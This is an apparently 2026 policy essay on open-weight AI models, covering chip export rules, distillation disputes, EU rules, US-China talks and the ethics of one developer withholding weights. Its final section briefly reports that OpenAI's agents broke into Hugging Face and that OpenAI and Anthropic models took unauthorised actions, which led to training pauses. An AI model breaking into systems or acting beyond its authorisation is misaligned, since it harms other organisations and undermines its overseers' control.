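The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible rate for training. Repeating one of the largest Chinese training runs on 750 chips would then take

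2 × 10^25 / (750 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 67 million seconds,

or just over two years. Few developers would wait that long for a model, so the rule is a serious barrier to training flagships. It does much less to stop a company from fine-tuning a finished model or training a small one.

The Commerce Department will consider licence applications case by case. Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue, according to VOA (2026).

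#### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. One source blamed the delay partly on closed developers' improved defences against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

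Moonshot rents the computing it uses for training and prefers overseas suppliers, so the rule affects it more directly. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. A source said the company expects the interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and estimated that its next flagship, Kimi K4, could be delayed until the middle of 2027. Moonshot is looking for computing capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

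These forecasts date from the first days of the rule and assume the worst case for Moonshot. If they are right, users would feel the effect gradually. When a developer releases a model every six months, its newest model is on average three months old, and with a release every twelve months, the average rises to six. People who rely on Moonshot would therefore be using models about three months older than before, unless they switched to another developer.

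Other developers may be able to keep publishing at their usual pace. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than their competitors do. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to use its chips, though Chinese suppliers still struggle to provide enough capacity for training. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but he thinks the restrictions could eventually make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign pressure, because companies will learn to train on domestic chips. In that case, the United States would have gained time but would be less able to restrict training later.

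The rule targets Chinese companies' computing, and it would slow a closed Chinese model just as much as an open one. It may make the models they finish more likely to be open, since a company short of chips gains more from letting others host its model. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on the weights of closed models. By the end of November, the US government was trying harder to prevent Chinese developers from training powerful models, but had set no general limit on publishing them.

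### Disputes over distillation

A developer can make up for some of the computing power it lacks through distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers. This takes much less work than developing the same abilities from scratch, and the developer needs only ordinary API access to the stronger model.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation and attributes it to changes in the model's architecture.

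Outsiders can't easily settle this. The accusers hold the records of who sent which requests, and they would benefit commercially from restrictions on their competitors. Similar answers from two models are weak evidence of distillation, because both may have learned from the same public text. Both accounts of K3 could be partly true, since a company can improve its architecture and still train on a rival's output. The report that stronger defences helped to delay GLM-5.5 suggests that distillation mattered to Z.ai, but it comes from one unnamed person and isn't about K3.

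Closed developers can do a good deal to limit distillation without a new law. They can find and close accounts that send unusual numbers of requests. Zhou says Anthropic also now prevents users from editing conversation history in ways that could draw out the model's written reasoning. Chan expects such defences to have an effect sooner than the limits on computing, because distillation is most useful in post-training, which shapes the smaller updates between flagship models.

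Defences like these work best against very large operations. But distillation sometimes needs only 1,000 examples, and a provider would have trouble telling so few requests from ordinary use. A closed developer also can't protect abilities that have already reached an open model, because anyone can distil that model on their own computers without a provider monitoring them.

A law could impose penalties, but its wording would matter. Universities and start-ups routinely distil models with permission, and the companies behind the July letter asked the US government not to treat this as theft. The Manhattan Institute says Chinese laboratories used fraudulent accounts. A law against fraud and the evasion of account bans would target that conduct without penalising distillation done with permission.

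### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act allows developers to publish weights but imposes duties on developers of the most capable models. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from preparing some of the technical documents required for closed models if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify for the exemption, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require some commercial users to obtain separate permission, as K3's does.

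The lighter treatment also ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 operations. The largest Chinese training runs exceed that threshold, which is a tenth of the one China has proposed. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

The developer of an open-weight model can do the testing before release, but afterwards it will not see many of the incidents it is supposed to report. The rules also don't cover many of the people who could make a model more dangerous. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

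The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and it can order a model's withdrawal from the European market. These penalties threaten companies with European customers, but a developer with little business in Europe could ignore them or exclude Europeans from its licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gives no rights to people who live in the European Union or companies based there. This exclusion keeps the model from companies that respect the licence but doesn't stop criminals from downloading it.

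### Amodei's proposals and a ban on use

Critics have accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. In his July post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei denied this and said the company had never advocated such a ban. He argued that preventing American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and that it would mainly shield American AI companies from competition. His argument is persuasive against a general ban but weaker against a narrow one, such as keeping insecure models out of power stations, which is meant to protect the user.

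Amodei proposed three measures instead. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and crack down on smuggling. He also wants it to deter industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt from the tests.

The chip controls are the most likely of the three to have a lasting effect on the supply of open models, because they can delay a model before anyone has a copy of it. Amodei supports them mainly to keep authoritarian governments from building stronger AI than America's, and he sees the effect on misuse as a further benefit. But the controls would also reduce the supply of free models to people who pose no threat, so they can concentrate power in AI even if governments don't restrict any releases. If Moonshot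 published half as often and no American company filled the gap, firms and universities around the world would depend more on closed developers, including Anthropic.

Mandatory testing deals with misuse more precisely, since it would allow the release of harmless models. But the tests would be harder for open models to pass, because adding filters isn't enough to fix an open model that fails. Its developer may have to retrain it or keep the weights private.

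American courts might limit how far a testing law could go. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. A developer could claim the same protection for weights, but a court might disagree because people cannot read weights the way they read source code.

A larger weakness is that an American law could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing an untested model. The US government could forbid American companies to host it, but people could still download it from abroad. If only American developers had to pass the tests, some users would switch to untested models. Amodei recognises this and says testing would have to be global, so China would need to take part.

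### The Manhattan Institute's trade

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, wants the government to increase the supply of American open models. The leading laboratories are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate on security threats without being accused of acting as a cartel. The institute proposes requiring any laboratory that uses this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

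American developers publish open models irregularly, so a company that builds on one can't be sure when a successor will appear. A regular release schedule would make American models a safer choice for such companies and could draw users away from Chinese models without a ban. It would also leave users less exposed to the decisions of a few Chinese companies and officials.

The institute accepts that a suitable model has to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' valuable secrets. It believes such models exist but calls the range narrow. The range could narrow further as Chinese models improve, because an American model would have to be more capable to attract users, and a more capable model is less likely to pass the evaluation. Lawmakers would also need to decide whether a laboratory keeps its legal protection when its scheduled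 model fails. Removing the protection would put evaluators under pressure to pass the model, but keeping it would give the laboratory less reason to prepare a model that can pass.

A legal right to cooperate could also weaken competition by making it easier for closed developers to agree on prices or on what to withhold. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting the right to specific activities, such as sharing information about attacks.

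### Could the United States and China agree on limits?

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, their governments announced a dialogue on AI. Boston 25 News reported in October that the two governments had made progress in talks on safety, governance, and a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. A notification system could help contain an attack that used an open model, but it would not limit what either country's companies publish.

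Both governments have reason to worry about the same kinds of misuse. China's commerce ministry justified its draft export rules partly by the danger that non-state groups could attack critical infrastructure. Akin reports that the draft would also ban exports of techniques for gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

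If the two governments promised not to allow the publication of certain models, each would quickly learn if the other's companies broke the agreement. Although a government can train a model in secret, nobody can secretly offer weights to the whole world. But by then it would be too late to withdraw the model, so the governments would also need to agree on tests to run before release. Each could run the same biological tests on its own developers' models and share the results without handing over the weights, though the other side would have to trust that the results were honest.

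A general limit on open weights would be much harder to negotiate, because China would lose more from it than the United States would. America's strongest models are already closed, while Chinese companies have gained customers and influence by publishing theirs. Beijing would probably want something in return, most obviously better access to chips. The United States has just moved in the opposite direction with its rule on overseas computing.

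Trade disputes could also crowd out discussion of safety. The day after the DeepSeek order, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of disregarding the understanding between the two leaders and threatened to take "all necessary measures". But in the same statement it called for full use of the AI dialogue, so it evidently still considers the talks worthwhile.

The most realistic agreement between the United States and China would cover only models that could help people make biological weapons. Few developers elsewhere can train models close to the frontier, so the agreement would reach most of the relevant companies. China could enforce its side through the export licences it has proposed, but it would have to make the "automatic" clearance of open releases depend on passing a safety test.

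## If others will release anyway, does one developer's choice matter?

Until governments agree on limits, each developer has to decide about its own weights, knowing that somebody else may publish a similar model. Many people conclude that restraint by one developer is futile. They reason as follows:

1. If this developer withholds its model, a rival will publish an equivalent one.
2. Withholding the model therefore changes nothing.
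3. Withholding it is therefore pointless.

Whether the first step is right depends on the model. It certainly holds for a model weaker than Kimi K3, which anyone can already download, but it may not hold for the best model in the world, because no rival has an equivalent to publish. For models in between, only a few companies could supply a substitute, and in late 2026 some of them became less likely to. Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max, and American chip rules threatened to delay the next flagships from Z.ai and Moonshot.

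A rival's model also has to be as dangerous as the original to be a true substitute. If rivals reduce their models' hacking abilities before release, as Tencent and Moonshot reportedly have, those models will help attackers less than an unaltered one would. And a developer's own release can help bring about the predicted rival releases, since rivals can distil the published model and finish their next one sooner.

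### What a delay of 5.6 months is worth

Even if a rival is certain to publish, withholding can still change when the public gets the model. Suppose a developer expects a rival to publish an equal model after 4 months with probability 0.8 and after 12 months with probability 0.2. Withholding then delays public access by an average of

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 months.

The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose the model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders who have the model need six months to fix them. If the developer publishes the weights immediately, attackers have six months to exploit the flaws. If it withholds the weights but gives defenders private access, attackers have two months if the rival publishes in month 4, and no time if the rival publishes in month 12. The average exposure falls from 6 months to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 months.

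If defenders get no early access, they can't start until the rival publishes. Attackers still have their six months, so the developer has only delayed the damage.

Withholding the model makes users wait 5.6 months for it. If defenders get early access, this wait spares the public 4.4 months of exposure. Withholding is therefore worthwhile if a month of exposure does at least 5.6 / 4.4 ≈ 1.3 times as much harm as a month of use does good. Users lose only the improvement over models they already have, so the case for waiting is strongest when a model is much better than its predecessors at hacking but only slightly better at ordinary work.

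If a defence against a biological threat took five years to build, the same delay would shorten the period of exposure by less than a tenth, from 60 months to 54.4.

### Glover and Parfit on making no difference

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this work, but knows that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he can't simply dismiss the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, though he points out that a hired killer could use it too.

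Glover looks for consequences the scientist has overlooked. A scientist who refuses can do something more useful, and a refusal on principle may make colleagues a little less willing to do such work. Glover admits that this may not justify refusing if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and can't find another job. A leading AI developer has much more influence than an obscure scientist, because rivals, customers and officials watch what it releases.

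The scientist could also claim that by taking the job, and perhaps working slowly, they would keep out someone more enthusiastic. Developers sometimes argue similarly that it is better for a careful company to publish first. But only one person can fill a vacancy, while any number of companies can publish weights. A careful company's release doesn't stop others from releasing models carelessly, and attackers can use whichever model suits them.

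Glover also warns against treating a small contribution as if it were zero. He imagines 100 bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. They later return, and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

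He contrasts this with an election, in which an extra vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing. Publishing a duplicate of an existing open model is like casting that extra vote, because attackers need only one such model. But if the new model is slightly better than any other open one, publishing it is more like taking a bean, since many small additions can add up to a large risk.

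Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* has a similar example, which the New Statesman retells. A thousand torturers each make a change too small for any victim to feel, but together they cause agony. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) raises the same question about the many people the Chernobyl explosion may have harmed slightly and imperceptibly.

Parfit also considers acts that are true duplicates. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made him worse off than he would have been anyway, but Parfit thinks both acted wrongly because they killed him together. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) examines his general claim that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong. If he is right, two developers that publish the same dangerous model in the same week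 share the blame, even though neither could have prevented the harm alone.

Parfit's reasoning gives a developer a reason not to take part in causing harm, but withholding a model doesn't protect anyone if a rival publishes an equivalent the next day. The developer has only avoided taking part itself, and Glover distrusts people who do this when others suffer as a result. Parfit's reasoning also applies to benefits, so a developer who believes that open models do more good than harm could use it to claim a share of the credit.

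### The unilateralist's curse

A rival may publish a harmful model even if nearly every developer thinks it should stay private. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this can happen without greed or malice. Suppose several developers have similar models and want only what is best for the world, but disagree about whether publishing would help. Any of them can publish alone, so the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Similarly, in an auction, the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

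In their model, a release has a true value, and each developer estimates it with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. If the true value is −1, so that the release does harm, each developer has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one of *n* developers makes this mistake is

1 − 0.84^*n*,

which is about 50 percent for four developers and over 80 percent for ten.

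Developers can correct for this by asking for stronger evidence when many others could also publish. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions about how often projects are good or bad, each of four developers should act only if its estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. The table uses their model to show the chance that at least one of four developers publishes.

| How the four developers decide | Harmful release (true value −1) | Beneficial release (true value 1) |
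|---|---|---|
| Publish if the estimate is above 0 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| Publish if the estimate is above 1 | 9% | 94% |
| Publish if above 1, but all underestimate the value by 1 | 0.5% | 50% |
| Publish if above 1, but all overestimate the value by 1 | 50% | 99.9% |

With unbiased developers, the stricter rule prevents most harmful releases and few beneficial ones. But if all four are already too pessimistic, they miss half of the beneficial releases. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong essay, makes this objection, arguing that fear of punishment, group loyalty and conformity already discourage people from acting alone, so a general rule of deferring to others would slow progress further. Bostrom and colleagues concede that Daniel Ellsberg might not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, if he had followed the rule. They reply that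 people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that the right amount of deference depends on whether a group is already biased toward acting or holding back.

AI developers are probably more inclined to publish than Ellsberg's colleagues were to leak. A company that publishes can gain users, recruits and publicity, while strangers bear most of the harm from misuse. This makes the last row of the table more realistic for developers than the third row, except at companies that earn their money by selling access and have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

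Regulation can produce the opposite bias. When several people can each veto a project, the most pessimistic one decides, and too few good projects go ahead. Toh and Jain's proposal for tiered access has this weakness, because the most restrictive of five ratings would determine how a developer may release a model. If the ratings contain independent errors, the system will often restrict harmless models.

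In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) thinks existing institutions usually keep the problem under control. For example, a drug researcher can send a doubtful molecule to the next stage of testing because later trials should reveal its dangers. He recommends extra caution where no such protection exists, and names future AI as a new, under-regulated technology with a small chance of extreme harm. Published weights fit his description well, since nobody can recall them if a later test reveals a danger.

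Developers could share their test results before deciding whether to release a model, or release it only if they think most other capable developers would approve. Following national law is less reliable because, as Bostrom and colleagues observe, the country most favourable to a project is likely to allow it. An American testing law would have this problem if China didn't have a similar one.

### How expecting a release can help cause it

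A developer that expects its rivals to publish has less reason to hold back, because withholding its model would lose it users without protecting anyone. If its rivals reason the same way, they all publish and conclude that their prediction was correct. If they had expected one another to hold back, they might all have done so. Glover describes similar "spirals", as when people sell a currency because others are selling it, which lowers confidence and leads to more selling. Officials can contribute too, if they assume that nothing can stop a release and so don't prepare safety tests.

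A mistaken belief about a rival can have large effects. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could cause an enormous explosion, and at first he told no one. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he changed his mind when war broke out because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and he set off Britain's project by confiding in his colleagues. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. But Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out the case for a bomb independently of him in 1940, so Britain would probably have started without him.

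In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that people worried about AI should consider trying to prevent dangerous systems from being built, as well as trying to make them safe. In his notes on the essay, Matuschak takes her central point to be that AI researchers had come to see slowing down as impossible and not worth attempting. Grace contrasts this with technical safety research, where people put enormous effort into very hard problems. She doubts that slowing AI is clearly harder than building a safe system before anyone builds a dangerous one.

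Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, replied in a forum discussion of Grace's essay that her examples of slowing down were very different from one another. They included spending less on computing, moving staff to safety work and being more careful about deployment. The distinction matters for open weights because a developer can withhold a model from the public without slowing its own research.

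Changing what developers expect their competitors to do can influence only those whose decisions depend on it. Alibaba might be more willing to withhold its models if it expected its competitors to do the same. Liang Wenfeng has promised to keep publishing DeepSeek's models, so he may do so whatever he expects from others.

### GPT-2, cloning and biological weapons

The release of GPT-2 is the closest historical precedent for today's decisions because it also concerned a model's weights. OpenAI held back the full model for nine months in 2019. Other groups replicated it in the meantime, but not everyone who did so published the result. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had trained his own version and would release it. After talking to OpenAI staff and others, he decided not to, partly because he wanted to support a norm of caution before more dangerous models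 appeared. Others published models of similar size before the end of the year, so his restraint had little effect on what the public could get. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse by November, which makes it hard to say what the delay achieved.

Biologists once collectively held back for longer. In 1974 a group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. As with frontier AI today, only a limited number of specialists could do this research. But they had no products to sell and were only postponing experiments for months.

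Nobody has shown that they have produced a cloned human baby, although scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997 and many countries have no treaty obligation to prevent human cloning. This restraint is good evidence against the idea that people always do whatever technology allows. It is a weak precedent for open weights, because few people want a cloned child, most find the idea repugnant, and a country gains no obvious military or commercial advantage from it. A breach also spreads less easily than open weights do. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a court sent him to prison. His experiment didn't give millions of people the means to repeat it.

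The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how restraint can fail. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The convention had no inspections that could have exposed the programme, and former Soviet scientists later said many of them had believed the Americans were cheating too.

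The Soviet case is a serious warning for any agreement not to build dangerous AI, because a state could train a model in secret. It is less of a warning for an agreement not to publish weights, because any violation would be public. The Soviet Union also did not want to give the weapons to everyone, even though it broke its promise to stop making them.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and the 2026 pauses

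On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI systems might soon do much of the research needed to build better ones, and that progress could then move faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing frontier development. They didn't call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

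The signatories accept much of the argument that one developer's restraint is futile, since they say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But they conclude that developers need a way to slow down together. It is less certain that developers would use it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, observes that because the letter asked only for the option, people could sign it even if they disagreed about whether a slowdown was needed yet. He cites a first-day count in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Many senior figures signed, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter.

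Willison (2026) points out in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI had also backed the July 24 letter against restricting open weights. The two positions are compatible, because developers could slow work on their most advanced systems and keep publishing weaker ones. But each strong model they publish gives more people a starting point for work outside the agreement. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that American companies and officials fear losing their lead in AI to China if they slow down alone, partly because Chinese open-weight models are catching up.

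Some companies did pause work on their own that summer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios. He later said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models, but both were also said to be working on more powerful models.

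The US government imposed other delays. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the government had forced OpenAI to postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers, after earlier restrictions had taken two of Anthropic's models offline for several weeks.

These episodes contradict the claim that competition prevents a leading company from pausing, even briefly. They are weaker evidence that a company would withhold its weights while rivals published theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic had an immediate reason to pause, because their own systems had attacked other organisations or might do so. They also kept their models and could resume training when they chose. A developer worried about misuse of its weights would have to withhold them for as long as the danger lasted, even if it kept losing users to competitors.
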